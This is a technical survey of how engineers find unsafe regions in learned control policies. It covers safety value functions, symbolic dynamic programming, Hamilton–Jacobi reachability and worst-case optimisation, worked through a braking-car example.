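# Formal verification and sampled testing for finding unsafe regions in learned control policies

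## Controllers, value functions and unsafe regions

A controller, or policy, is a function that maps the measured state of a physical system to an action, such as how hard to brake, which way to steer or how much thrust to give a rotor. Engineers can write this function by hand or train it, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. The trained policy is usually a neural network. A high reward in training does not guarantee how the policy will behave in any particular later run. For example, a policy can drive a simulated car safely in thousands of runs and still crash it from a few starting states that none of those runs visited.

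Engineers look for unsafe states in two ways. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically how the policy behaves across whole sets of states at once. In sampled testing, they run the policy in a simulator from starting points chosen at random or by a directed search, and record the failures.

### The closed loop

A system's state is the list of numbers that, together with the actions, determines what happens next. For a car heading straight at a wall, the distance d to the wall and the speed v are very nearly enough. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. The closed loop is the policy and dynamics running together, with each step's action shaping the next state. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) write the next state of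 a system that moves in discrete steps as f(x, π(x)), where x is the current state, π the policy and f the dynamics. If nothing in the closed loop is random, each starting state has exactly one future.

The car makes a good running example, because anyone can check its arithmetic by hand. It starts at distance d from the wall, 60 m unless stated otherwise, with a speed v above zero and at most 20.1 m/s (about 72 km/h). Full braking takes 5 m/s off the speed every second. The learned policy holds its speed until d ≤ 2v, with d in metres and v in metres per second, and then brakes fully until the car stops. At 10 m/s it starts to brake 20 m from the wall, at 15 m/s 30 m from it. In other words, it brakes when the wall is two seconds away. (Strictly, the state needs a third entry that records whether braking has begun. Without it a slow car would brake itself back out of the zone d ≤ 2v and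 let go of the pedal.)

A safety requirement specifies what must never happen. It can be expressed as a margin h(s), a number that is negative exactly when the state s is a failure and so must stay at zero or above for the whole run. For the car, h is d. If the calculation continues past the wall, a margin of −3 means that the car needed three more metres. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time. Each requirement in that language has a "robustness" function, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it.

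Open-loop properties of a policy do not involve dynamics. For example, "whenever d ≤ 2v, the output is full braking" can be checked at any given state by evaluating the policy once. The car's policy passes this check by construction, but the check does not show whether two seconds' warning is enough to stop, which depends on the brakes and on everything that happens after braking begins. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes open-loop verification as certifying the network in isolation. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, states that tools that do this cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

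The same study describes a way round this. In a method named VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues start from a proof that any controller which keeps its actions within certain limits keeps the system safe for ever. They then need only an open-loop check that the network respects those limits, because the earlier proof already accounts for the dynamics.

### Three functions called "value function"

The term "value function" comes from reinforcement learning, and papers on safe control use it for three different things. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) defines all three.

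The expected return of a policy π from state s is the average, over all random outcomes, of the total reward that π collects from s onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains policies to increase this quantity. The return may include a penalty for crashing, but enough reward elsewhere can outweigh the penalty because it is only one term in the sum.

The second is the safety value function of a given policy, the worst margin that the run from s ever reaches:

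V^π(s) = min h(s_t) over all times t ≥ 0, with s_0 = s.

The value of a run is its lowest clearance, not the sum or average of its clearances over time. A run that stays 30 m from the wall for a minute and then goes 1 m into it has the value −1. If V^π(s) is negative, the policy π fails from s.

The third is the best margin that any policy could achieve from the same state:

V*(s) = max V^π(s) over all policies π.

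Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, computes this last function, and *CrossSafe* (2026) defines it in the same form. Its sign sorts every state. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the value is zero or above where some policy can avoid failure, and negative where none can. It is a fact about the car and the wall, and a bad driver does not change it. A policy that never brakes has a negative V^π at 60 m and 10 m/s, while V* there is comfortably positive. (Li and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, use the opposite sign, with positive h for a violation, so their formulas have max and min exchanged.)

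A value function that averages over runs can hide rare failures, so a good value does not show that a policy is always safe. Much of safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize return while keeping its expected cost under a budget, but expected cost is also an average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a simple example. If ninety runs have cost 0 and ten have cost 100, the mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, even though one run in ten has four times the budgeted cost. They found the same pattern in trained policies. On PointGoal1, a simulated navigation task with hazards, constrained policy optimization (CPO) produced policies with a mean cost of 19 against a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139. These policies also had a mean return of only 2.9. Three other algorithms achieved mean returns above 25, but their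 mean costs exceeded the budget.

The average over the worst tenth of runs is a better measure than the mean, but it can still obscure rare, severe failures. If one run in a thousand has a loss of 100 and the rest have a loss of 0, the mean is 0.1 and the average of the worst tenth is only 1. Such tail averages are also slow to estimate, because runs seldom reach the states that produce the worst outcomes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives this reason for language-model agents, and it also holds for cars.

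So V^π is the function to know. For most systems nobody can write it down, and the usual substitute is a critic, a neural network trained to approximate it. Training relies on an equation that the true function satisfies:

V^π(s) = min { h(s), V^π(s′) }, where s′ is the state one step after s.

The worst margin from a state onward equals the worse of the current margin and the worst margin from the next state onward. A candidate function other than the true value function violates this equation by some amount, called its residual. Training samples states at random and reduces the average squared residual, usually for a slightly discounted version of the equation so that the iteration converges.

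A low residual on the sampled states does not guarantee a low residual elsewhere, so the critic is only an estimate and can classify unsafe states as safe. Yang and colleagues identify two sources of error. The network does not fit its equation exactly, and the discount makes the predicted safe set too large even with a perfect fit. In their simplest test case, a two-dimensional system called the double integrator, the critic's safe set was larger than the true one after ordinary training, and removing the excess required further training on counterexamples.

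Li and colleagues measure the same kind of error directly. Their false-safe rate is the fraction of starting states classed as safe by the critic from which the policy in fact fails. They also prove where such errors can lie. If the critic's estimate of the best achievable margin is off by at most ε everywhere, it can mistake a state from which failure is unavoidable for a safe one only where the true value is within ε of zero, in a band along the edge of the safe set. They assume this error bound, and they say it is hard to know in general when such a bound holds.

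### Whose failure is it?

The unsafe region of a policy is the set of starting states from which the closed loop ends in failure, or equivalently the states where V^π is negative. Some of these states would lead to failure under any policy.

Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. Full braking slows it by 5 m/s in the first second, but the car reaches the wall before that second is up. V* is negative in this state, meaning that no policy can avoid the crash from there. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use the example of a car already moving too fast to brake in time to explain why it is not enough to block actions that lead directly to a crash, since the action that made the crash unavoidable may have been taken many steps earlier.

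Where V^π is negative but V* is not, another policy would have kept the system safe, so the failure is a policy failure. At some point in such a run, the system moves from a state where a better policy could still keep it safe to one where no policy could. Schmalz and Jain (2026) call this a fault in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, and define it as a safe state paired with the policy's action there, when that action can lead to an unsafe state. They use "unsafe region" only for the states from which no policy can keep the system safe. This is narrower than the meaning above, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which set of states each figure covers.

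Outside small examples, V* is unavailable, so testers rely on experiments. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, simulated collisions at road intersections, rewound each one by the vehicle's minimum reaction time, and reran it with either changed settings for the same planner or a separate collision-avoiding policy in control. If the rerun ends without a crash, the failure was avoidable. A second crash shows only that these replacements could not prevent it when they took over that late. A collision that nothing could prevent half a second before impact may have been easy to prevent five seconds before, and it would then still be a policy failure when judged from the starting state.

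Threshold failures, which come from a misplaced switching point between actions, tend to escape testing. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports what appears to be one on Cartpole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The controller switches between a policy that pursues the task and one trained only for safety, and every mistake happened after it had switched to the safety policy too late. The switching point may not be the only cause. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed sharply just beforehand, which the authors take as a sign that the safety policy had had little training on those states. The number of mistakes also depended heavily on which safety policy was used, ranging from none to more than 25.

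A boundary failure is confined to a thin set of states at the edge of the safe set or the operating range. On a similar cart and pole, *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces one group of failures to states where the cart is close to the right-hand end of its track and the pole leans strongly to the right. These states are near such an edge, but some may be unrecoverable, in which case no controller could prevent the failures there.

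A single failure can occur at both a switching point and the edge of the operating range. The car's policy starts braking at d = 2v, and its operating range ends at 20.1 m/s. High speeds are the most suspect because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance the policy allows for braking grows only in proportion to speed.

### What a method can answer

Asking whether the controller is safe combines three questions that need different evidence: whether a failure exists, where it is, and how large the unsafe region is.

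One counterexample, a concrete state or run that violates the requirement, is enough to show that a controller can fail. Describing the whole unsafe set is far more work, but researchers have done it for some systems. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) characterises all the unsafe behaviours of two neural networks trained to drive on a simulated highway. The size of an unsafe set depends on the measure chosen. For example, an unsafe band of speeds near 20.1 m/s is far larger under a measure that treats all speeds up to 20.1 m/s as equally likely than under one based on town traffic, where hardly anyone drives that fast. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) draws a related distinction among testing methods, according to whether they find some failure, find the most likely one or estimate the probability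 of failure.

A verification method is sound if, within its stated model, it never certifies an unsafe system as safe. A proof that assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s² does not apply to a wet road on which they deliver 3. A method is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

Most sound methods work with an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. For example, if cars start 60 m from the wall at speeds from 10 to 15 m/s and none brakes during the first second, the fastest is then 45 m from the wall and the slowest 50 m. A verifier might store these states as a box with distances from 45 to 50 m and speeds from 10 to 15 m/s. The box contains every reachable state, but it also contains unreachable ones, such as a car at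 45 m doing 10 m/s, because a car at that speed would still be at 50 m. The verifier computes the next step from the whole box, including the unreachable states, so the excess can grow from step to step.

If the boxes never touch the wall, no real car does either, and Kresse and colleagues call such a controller certified safe. If a box does touch the wall, it may do so only at positions no real car would reach, so failure to certify a controller is not by itself evidence of danger. Better engineering cannot always resolve this uncertainty. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, whether the system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

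Completeness is easier to achieve for a neural network on its own than for the closed loop. Akinwande and colleagues describe how current verifiers recover it by branch-and-bound. When the bounds on the network's output are too loose to decide whether a property holds, the verifier splits the set of inputs, or splits on whether a particular neuron is active, and bounds each piece separately. It stops when it has verified every piece or found a counterexample in one. The number of pieces can become very large. Exact formulations also exist for the closed loop, but according to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), computational limits often lead researchers to use methods that are sound but incomplete.

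Falsification, by contrast, searches for counterexamples by running the system and does not try to cover every state. Any crash it finds happened in an actual run of the simulated system, so it is not a false alarm. Manganaris and colleagues note that the approach is effective at finding bugs. However, a search that finds no counterexample does not guarantee that the system is safe.

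## Exact value functions in closed form

A simulation gives the value of V^π at one starting state. For some controllers, V^π has a formula that holds at every state, and solving the inequality V^π < 0 then gives the unsafe region.

The method that derives such formulas is symbolic dynamic programming. Ordinary dynamic programming computes a value function backwards: it starts with the value at the end of a run, works out the value one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and keeps the results in a table with one entry per state. Distance and speed are continuous, so a table for the car would need infinitely many entries. Symbolic dynamic programming runs the same recursion on formulas. Sanner, Delgado and de Barros (2012), in *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Discrete and Continuous State MDPs*, extended it to problems whose states mix continuous variables with yes-or-no ones. (An MDP,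 or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a system that moves in steps, partly at random and partly in response to chosen actions.)

### Functions written as cases

The method stores every function as a list of cases. Each case pairs a condition with the formula that applies where the condition holds, and no two conditions overlap. The car's policy already has this form, since the car brakes fully if d ≤ 2v and keeps a constant speed if d > 2v.

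Sanner and colleagues illustrate the form with a knapsack of capacity 100 that already holds a weight k. Two further loads, x₁ and x₂, can each be added whole or left out. The best achievable reward is x₁ + x₂ if both fit, the larger load that fits if only one can be added, and 0 if neither fits. No earlier algorithm for this class of problems could solve this one exactly, because earlier exact methods needed every boundary between cases to compare one variable with a constant. The condition for both loads to fit, x₁ + x₂ + k ≤ 100, involves three variables. The car's switching line, d = 2v, also involves more than one variable.

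Each backward step begins with the value function from the previous round, which is a formula in the next state. The dynamics give the next state as a formula in the current one, and the program substitutes that formula into the value function. If the dynamics have cases of their own, the program adds their conditions to those already in the value function. When a yes-or-no variable changes at random, the program computes the result for each outcome, multiplies it by that outcome's probability and adds the two products.

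Adding two case functions takes an operation called the cross-sum. It pairs every case of one function with every case of the other, requires both conditions to hold, and adds the two formulas:

{φ₁: f₁; φ₂: f₂} ⊕ {ψ₁: g₁; ψ₂: g₂} = {φ₁∧ψ₁: f₁+g₁; φ₁∧ψ₂: f₁+g₂; φ₂∧ψ₁: f₂+g₁; φ₂∧ψ₂: f₂+g₂}

The program adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows by pairing their cases. This gives one function for each available action, and the program takes the largest at every state. Maximisation also pairs the cases, but it splits each pair, with formulas f and g, into a part where f > g, which keeps f, and a part where f ≤ g, which keeps g. The comparison f > g becomes a new condition, which is how a value function acquires boundaries that appear in neither the dynamics nor the reward.

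Many of the resulting conditions are contradictory, such as "d > 2v and d < v" for a car moving forwards. The program deletes, or prunes, those cases. The result is again a list of cases, so the next backward step can start from it.

Sanner and colleagues use these operations to compute the best expected return. To compute a safety margin instead, the only change is to replace the sum in the recursion with a minimum, because V^π is the worse of the current margin and the later one. A minimum works the same way as a maximisation, with the inequalities reversed.

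Evaluating an existing controller is simpler than finding the best one, because there are no actions to compare. According to the documentation of pyRDDLGym, a software toolkit for planning problems, the user supplies the policy in case form and the program substitutes it into the dynamics and the reward. This removes the maximisation over actions and leaves the other operations unchanged. A neural network built from ReLU units, each of which outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, also has a case form, though usually with an enormous number of cases.

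### The car, solved

For the car, one step of the recursion can conveniently cover a whole phase of the run, first coasting and then braking. The distance to the wall never grows, so clearance is smallest at the end of each phase, and the recursion still finds the smallest clearance of the run with these longer steps.

Once the car has stopped, its margin V₀ is its distance d from the wall. One phase earlier, it is braking at 5 m/s² from speed v and needs v²/10 metres to stop, so substituting the distance that remains into V₀ gives d − v²/10. The recursion takes the minimum of this and the current margin d, which produces two cases. Pruning removes the case where d is smaller, because it requires v²/10 to be negative. That leaves V₁ = d − v²/10.

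In the coasting phase the policy holds its speed until d = 2v. If d > 2v, the next distance is 2v. If d ≤ 2v, the car is already inside the braking zone and the distance does not change. Substituting both cases into V₁ gives the margin under the policy:

M(d, v) = 2v − v²/10 if d > 2v, and d − v²/10 if d ≤ 2v

or, in one line, M(d, v) = min(d, 2v) − v²/10. The minimum with the current d again adds nothing.

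Computing V*, the best margin any policy could achieve, requires maximising over actions. Let y be the distance the driver coasts before braking, anywhere from 0 to d. The margin is then d − y − v²/10, which must be maximised over y for all d and v together. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Continuous State and Action MDPs* (Zamani, Sanner and Fang, 2012) gives a symbolic method for doing this. Within one case, a linear or quadratic formula in y can be largest only at an end of the allowed interval or where its slope in y is zero. These points are all formulas in the state, so the method substitutes each for y and takes the maximum of the resulting case functions. For the car, the slope is −1 everywhere, which leaves only the two ends. Braking at once (y = 0) gives d − v²/10, and never braking (y = d) gives −v²/10. The first is larger whenever d is positive, so V*(d, v) = d − v²/10. Braking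 more gently or releasing the pedal on the way would only lengthen the stop.

The two formulas separate unavoidable crashes from policy failures. When d < v²/10, V* is negative and the crash is unavoidable. The car at 10 m and 20 m/s from the previous section is one example, with a value of −30. The policy failures are the states where d ≥ v²/10 but M is negative. In those states, the smaller of d and 2v is below v²/10. Since d is not below v²/10, 2v must be, which means v > 20. Above 20 m/s, the policy therefore fails from every starting distance.

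From 60 m the two margins compare as follows.

| Speed (m/s) | Margin under the policy, M (m) | Best achievable margin, V* (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 23.9 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 20.1 | −0.201 | 19.599 |

The car is still moving at about 1.4 m/s when it hits the wall if it starts at the top of its operating range, even though it had almost 20 m to spare when it set off. It fails at speeds between 20 and 20.1 m/s, which make up about half a per cent of the range.

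The lost margin, V* − M, is the distance the car coasts before braking, which is d − 2v when it starts outside the braking zone and zero when it starts inside. At 10 m/s the car has 50 m to spare and coasts 40 m, which is harmless, but at 20.1 m/s it has only 19.599 m to spare and coasts 19.8 m. The switching rule causes this failure because above 20 m/s the stopping distance, v²/10, exceeds the 2v that the rule leaves for braking.

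The same algebra gives the repair if we replace the two seconds in the rule with an unknown warning time c, so that the policy brakes when d ≤ cv. Its margin is then min(d, cv) − v²/10, and every avoidable crash disappears if cv ≥ v²/10 for all speeds in the range, which means c ≥ 2.01. Adding a hundredth of a second to the original two is enough, though it leaves no clearance at top speed. A warning of 2.5 seconds leaves 9.8 m there. No fixed warning time works at all speeds, because a rule with c seconds fails above 10c m/s. Braking when d ≤ v²/10 + 5 leaves 5 m at every speed, provided that the car had that much to spare at the start. Kinathil, Soh and Sanner (2020), in *Analytic Decision Analysis via Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Parameterized Hybrid MDPs*, apply symbolic dynamic programming to problems with unknown parameters, and one use they give is analysing a policy's performance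 as a function of its own parameters.

### Decision diagrams and run times

The car example has two cases. Larger problems have many more, and listing them separately repeats the same conditions many times. Sanner and colleagues report that an implementation that doesn't try to merge and simplify cases often cannot get past the first or second backward step.

Their remedy is a data structure called the extended algebraic decision diagram, or XADD, which works like a flowchart. Each node holds one test, such as d ≤ 2v, with branches for true and false, and each end point, or leaf, holds a formula. To evaluate the function at a state, the program starts at the top and follows the branches to a leaf. Where two parts of the diagram are identical, the program stores one copy and points both branches to it. Spotting identical parts requires a standard form, so tests appear in the same order along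 every path, and the implementation accepts only polynomials, which have a unique written form. Substitution and maximisation can put tests out of order, so the program must re-sort the diagram after each.

The program also prunes the diagram. If all the tests are linear, it uses a linear-programming solver to check whether any state satisfies all the conditions along a path, and deletes the paths that no state can follow. This check is not available for nonlinear tests, so it would not have caught the impossible condition v²/10 < 0 in the car example.

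Sanner and colleagues tested the method on two planning problems for a Mars rover that has to photograph several sites. The linear version has time and energy as its continuous variables. A photograph earns 110 points if the rover takes it within a set time window with enough energy in reserve, and the required energy rises through the day. They solved this version exactly for up to five sites and eight steps, with every run under 400 seconds and every diagram under 2,000 nodes. The nonlinear version uses the rover's two coordinates as variables, and the reward falls with the square of its distance from the site. They report results for only three steps and four sites in this version, and the diagrams were already larger, at up to 5,000 nodes. They attribute most of the difference to pruning. With three sites in the linear version, time and memory grew roughly in proportion to the number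 of steps with pruning and faster without it. They say these were the first exact solutions for problems of this kind with general linear and nonlinear boundaries.

A simpler alternative is to lay a grid over the state space and compute a value at each grid point. Jeong, Jaggi and Sanner (2021), in *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Continuous State MDPs with Linear Program Transitions*, compared grids with the exact symbolic method on problems such as traffic signals, where finding the next state requires solving a small optimisation problem. With two continuous variables and 100 grid values for each, one backward step would need 100 million of these optimisations for every action. For the traffic problem, they ran out of memory beyond 14 grid values. In another problem, buying network bandwidth, the exact value function has several distinct pieces along the demand axis, some of which coarse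 grids missed. A grid of whole-number speeds would miss the car's failing band in the same way, because the band lies between 20 and 20.1 m/s and M is exactly zero at 20. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that grids can take less computation over long horizons, where the symbolic value function may become large and complicated.

### A threshold rule from inventory control

The car example used algebra to find a fault in a switching rule that a person had chosen. In inventory control, the rule itself is derived algebraically. The classic result is the (s, S) policy, in which the manager orders enough to bring stock up to a level S whenever it falls below a level s.

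Take a shop with x items in stock that must decide how many, y, to order. Each item ordered costs 0.5, each item left over costs 2 and each item short costs 2. Suppose demand will be exactly 4. If the order takes the stock past 4, every further item adds to the cost, so the best y in that case is the smallest one allowed. If the stock stays below 4, each further item costs 0.5 and saves 2, so the best y is the largest allowed. Maximising over y therefore gives

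order = 4 − x if x < 4, and 0 if x ≥ 4

with a total cost of (4 − x)/2 in the first case and 2(x − 4) in the second. In this small example s and S are both 4. A fixed charge for placing an order would push them apart, because very small orders would no longer pay.

Evaluating a faulty rule takes the same steps as for the car. If the shop orders only up to 3, its cost exceeds the optimum by 1.5 at any stock below 3, by 1.5(4 − x) between 3 and 4, and by zero above 4. The difference between the two case functions gives the extra cost of the misplaced threshold at every stock level.

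Zamani and colleagues solved a much harder version, in which up to three products share a limited warehouse, demand switches at random between high and low, and the shop orders once a month for up to six months. They knew of no earlier exact formula for the best order at every stock level in the shared-warehouse problem. Without pruning, their program could not solve more than two months, even for a single product. They also solved a nine-decision problem with two linked reservoirs, where the continuous action is how long to drain water through the turbines.

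### Trading exactness for size

Some value functions have so many pieces that even an XADD becomes unmanageable. Vianna, Sanner and de Barros (2013), in *Bounded Approximate Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Hybrid MDPs*, merge leaves after each backward step to shrink the diagram, and track the error this introduces.

To merge two leaves, the program searches for the single linear formula whose largest deviation from the two originals, each over its own region, is as small as possible. All the formulas are linear and the regions have flat sides, so the largest deviation always occurs at a corner. A region can have exponentially many corners, so instead of listing them all, the program fits a formula to a few, finds the corner where that formula deviates most, adds it to the set and fits again. This technique, called constraint generation, stops when the error no longer changes, at which point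 the fit is provably the best possible. If the error is within the permitted ε, the program keeps the merged formula and removes from the diagram any tests that the merger made redundant.

Errors add up over the steps, so without discounting, the value function is off by at most Hε after H steps. On a rover problem and an inventory problem, Vianna and colleagues measured a roughly tenfold reduction in time even for small ε, and the actual error was usually less than a third of the bound.

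For finding unsafe regions, the error bound matters more than the typical error. If an approximate margin is accurate to within E, its sign is reliable only at states where its size exceeds E. Any other state could be safe or unsafe. The car's deepest policy failure from 60 m is 0.201 m, so an approximation with an error bound of half a metre could show no failing speeds and still be within its guarantee. An engineer who wants to rule out such shallow failures has to treat every state with an approximate margin below E as suspect.

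### Searching for the worst scenario by optimisation

The worst scenario is enough to show whether a controller can fail and how badly, so answering those questions doesn't require a formula for every state. In *Bounded-Error Policy Optimization for Mixed Discrete-Continuous MDPs*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2025) find this scenario using constraint-generation policy optimisation (CGPO).

CGPO alternates between two optimisation problems. The inner problem holds the policy fixed and searches over all starting states and all possible action sequences for the scenario in which the policy falls furthest short of the best plan. The outer problem chooses the policy parameters that minimise the largest shortfall across all scenarios found so far. The new policy goes back to the inner problem, and the loop ends when the inner problem finds no scenario that would change the answer. The inner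 problem alone is enough to evaluate a policy that somebody else has supplied.

Gimelfarb and colleagues work through a small example in which a particle starts somewhere between 0 and 5 and should reach 10 in a single move. The policy has the form a = b + ws, where s is the starting position and a is the move. With one arbitrary scenario, a start at 0, solving the outer problem gives b = 10 and w = 0, so the particle always moves by 10. Solving the inner problem then gives the start where this rule does worst, s = 5, from which the particle overshoots to 15. When the outer problem is solved again with both scenarios, w becomes −1 and the rule becomes a = 10 − s. No start has any shortfall under that rule, so the loop stops.

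Gurobi, a commercial solver, handles both problems using branch-and-bound. It tracks the worst scenario found so far and an upper limit on how bad any scenario could be. CGPO differs from falsification in having this upper limit, which proves that no bad scenario exists if it falls to zero.

On inventory control with random demand between 2 and 6, CGPO recovered exact (s, S) rules. These and simple linear rules, such as "order 4 minus the stock", had the smallest worst-case error of the policy types tried. A policy that always ordered the same amount did badly, and its worst scenario was a run of high demand that used up the stock. With two connected reservoirs, the worst scenario for a constant release was a drought that drained both. The objective penalized overflow ten times as heavily as a shortage, so the best constant release was large enough to prevent floods but too large for dry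 spells. A release proportional to the water level kept the reservoirs within safe levels even in its worst scenario.

The aircraft example is a simplified model of vertical take-off, with two masses on opposite ends of a pole and an upward force that has to hold the pole at a target angle. In the worst scenario from the first round, the policy applied no force and the pole lost its balance. By the last round, the solver could find no scenario with a cost above zero. This guarantee is narrow because the starting state was fixed and the run lasted only six steps of 0.1 seconds each. The reservoir search, by contrast, covered a range of starting levels.

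Applying CGPO to safety also requires a careful definition of shortfall. If the car's score is its clearance from the wall, its shortfall against the best plan from 60 m is the coasting distance, 60 − 2v. This is largest for the slowest cars, so the inner problem would return a slow car that stops safely. If the score instead counts only the metres by which a car overruns the wall, the shortfall is zero for every safe run, and the worst scenario from 60 m is the car at 20.1 m/s. Comparing with the best plan still helps here because it excludes unavoidable crashes, since the shortfall is zero if no plan could have done better.

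The numerical settings also matter when the unsafe set is thin. Gimelfarb and colleagues let the solver stop once its answer was within 5 per cent of the limit. Gurobi cannot handle strict inequalities, so they encoded "a is greater than b" as "a is at least b plus a small tolerance", usually 0.00001, which excludes any state that falls inside the tolerance. The excluded states form slivers at the policy's switching points. These are far too narrow to hide the car's failing band, but the program could miss a failure confined to the switching line itself.

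CGPO is not guaranteed to terminate in general, but it did for most of the policy types tested, and each round gives a usable policy with an error bound. Each run was capped at two hours, and run times were not reported because they varied too unpredictably.

### Which systems qualify

The methods differ in the dynamics and the randomness they accept.

| Method | Dynamics | Randomness |
|---|---|---|
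| Symbolic dynamic programming with a finite set of actions (Sanner and colleagues) | Any function in case form in theory, polynomials in the XADD implementation | Random yes-or-no events |
| The same with continuous actions (Zamani and colleagues) | Piecewise linear | Random yes-or-no events |
| Bounded approximation (Vianna and colleagues) | Piecewise linear | Random yes-or-no events |
| CGPO (Gimelfarb and colleagues) | Linear, polynomial or general nonlinear, over a fixed number of steps | Noise within a chosen interval |

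In the first three, a random event can select which formula moves the state, but each formula must give a single result. They can therefore model a gust of wind that is either on or off, but not one whose strength follows a bell-shaped distribution. Control theory has long had an exact solution for bell-shaped noise, but only when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, with neither split into cases, which rules out controllers that switch.

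CGPO handles continuous noise by choosing an interval that contains the noise at each step with probability p, then planning for the worst values inside it. Over T steps, the guarantee holds with probability p^T. Gimelfarb and colleagues used p = 0.995, which gives about 95 per cent over the ten steps of the reservoir problem.

In *Robust Optimization for Hybrid MDPs with State-dependent Noise*, Zamani, Sanner and colleagues applied the same idea to symbolic dynamic programming for piecewise linear dynamics. Their program first minimises the value over the noise, as if an opponent chose it, and then maximises over the actions. The interval that bounds the noise may depend on the state, so a model can include more turbulence in some places than in others. For a 95 per cent probability of success over five steps, each interval must contain 99 per cent of the noise. They solved problems with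 up to six continuous variables, including unmanned aircraft navigation, over seven steps, and each step took less than three hours.

Their worked example is a reservoir that must stay between 200 and 4,500 units. Draining it releases 2,000 units, and on most days up to 400 units of rain may fall. The reward is minus infinity outside the safe range, so a value of minus infinity marks the levels from which no action is sure to keep the reservoir safe, much as a negative V* does for the car. To shorten the algebra, they fix the rain at zero, and the resulting rule leaves the reservoir undrained up to 4,500. If the level is 4,400, 400 units of rain would then cause an overflow that draining would have prevented, which is a threshold failure. Minimising over all possible rainfall lowers the switching point to 4,100.

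## Proving error bounds for learned value functions

Symbolic dynamic programming works when the value function keeps a manageable form from one backward step to the next. A pendulum's value function does not, because gravity's pull depends on the sine of the pendulum's angle. The first backward step puts a sine into the formula, and each later step nests another sine inside it. For such systems, engineers use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, which describes the value function with an equation and solves that equation approximately.

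### The Hamilton–Jacobi equation

The equation comes from shrinking the time step. In discrete steps, V*(s) is the smaller of the current margin h(s) and the best value reachable one step later. Over a very short time dt, an action u moves the state x by f(x, u)dt and changes the value by ∇V·f(x, u)dt, where the gradient ∇V lists the slopes of V in each state variable. Letting dt go to zero leaves

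min { h(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) } = 0.

At every state, either the value equals the current margin h, or the best available action holds the value constant. The car's formula, V* = d − v²/10, satisfies this condition. Its slopes are 1 in distance and −v/5 in speed. Braking at a rate u between 0 and 5 m/s² changes the distance at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −u, so the value changes at the rate −v + uv/5. The largest rate is zero, at full braking. The margin h exceeds V* by v²/10, which is never negative.

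For a fixed policy, the maximum over u disappears and the equation describes V^π instead. Even then, as Yang and colleagues note, it has no closed-form solution in most cases. The value at a state depends on the whole motion that follows, which seldom has a simple formula. V can also have kinks where it has no gradient, for instance where the best action switches. Identifying the right function then requires a broader definition of a solution, called the viscosity solution.

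The traditional approach solves the equation numerically on a grid. The result approaches the true function as the grid gets finer, but its accuracy usually isn't guaranteed at any particular spacing. *Computing Sound Lower and Upper Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) tested a standard toolbox on a simulated car that had to steer round an obstacle to a target. At a spacing of 0.3, the toolbox classed some states as able to reach the target safely, but at 0.05 it classed those same states as unable to.

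Neural networks work better with many state variables, but a network's output is evidence about a state only if its error at that state has a known bound. A claim about a whole region requires a bound at every state in it.

### From residual to error

Nobody can measure a network's error directly, because the true value function is unknown. The residual is easier to measure, since it depends only on the network, the margin and the dynamics. A bound on the residual would be enough to bound the error if a small residual everywhere implied a small error everywhere.

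For the plain safety equation, V(s) = min{h(s), V(s′)}, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. Suppose a network returns −100 for every state of the car. No car in the operating range overruns the wall by close to 100 m, so h(s) is always greater than −100 and the minimum is always −100. The residual is therefore zero everywhere, yet at 60 m and 10 m/s, where the true margin is 10 m, the error is 110 m.

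A discount factor γ below 1 rules out such false solutions. Let T be the operation on the right-hand side of a discounted equation, which turns one candidate function into another. The true solution satisfies V = TV, and the residual of a candidate W is the gap between W and TW. Write ‖A − B‖ for the largest gap between two functions over all states. T is a contraction if it always shrinks this gap by at least the factor γ, so that ‖TA − TB‖ ≤ γ‖A − B‖. If the residual is at most ρ everywhere, then

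‖W − V‖ ≤ ‖W − TW‖ + ‖TW − TV‖ ≤ ρ + γ‖W − V‖,

and moving the last term to the left gives

‖W − V‖ ≤ ρ/(1 − γ).

The error bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1. A residual limit ρ of 0.01 gives an error bound of 0.1 when γ is 0.9, 1 when γ is 0.99 and 10 when γ is 0.999. The bound holds only if the residual is at most ρ at every state, which random checks can support only statistically.

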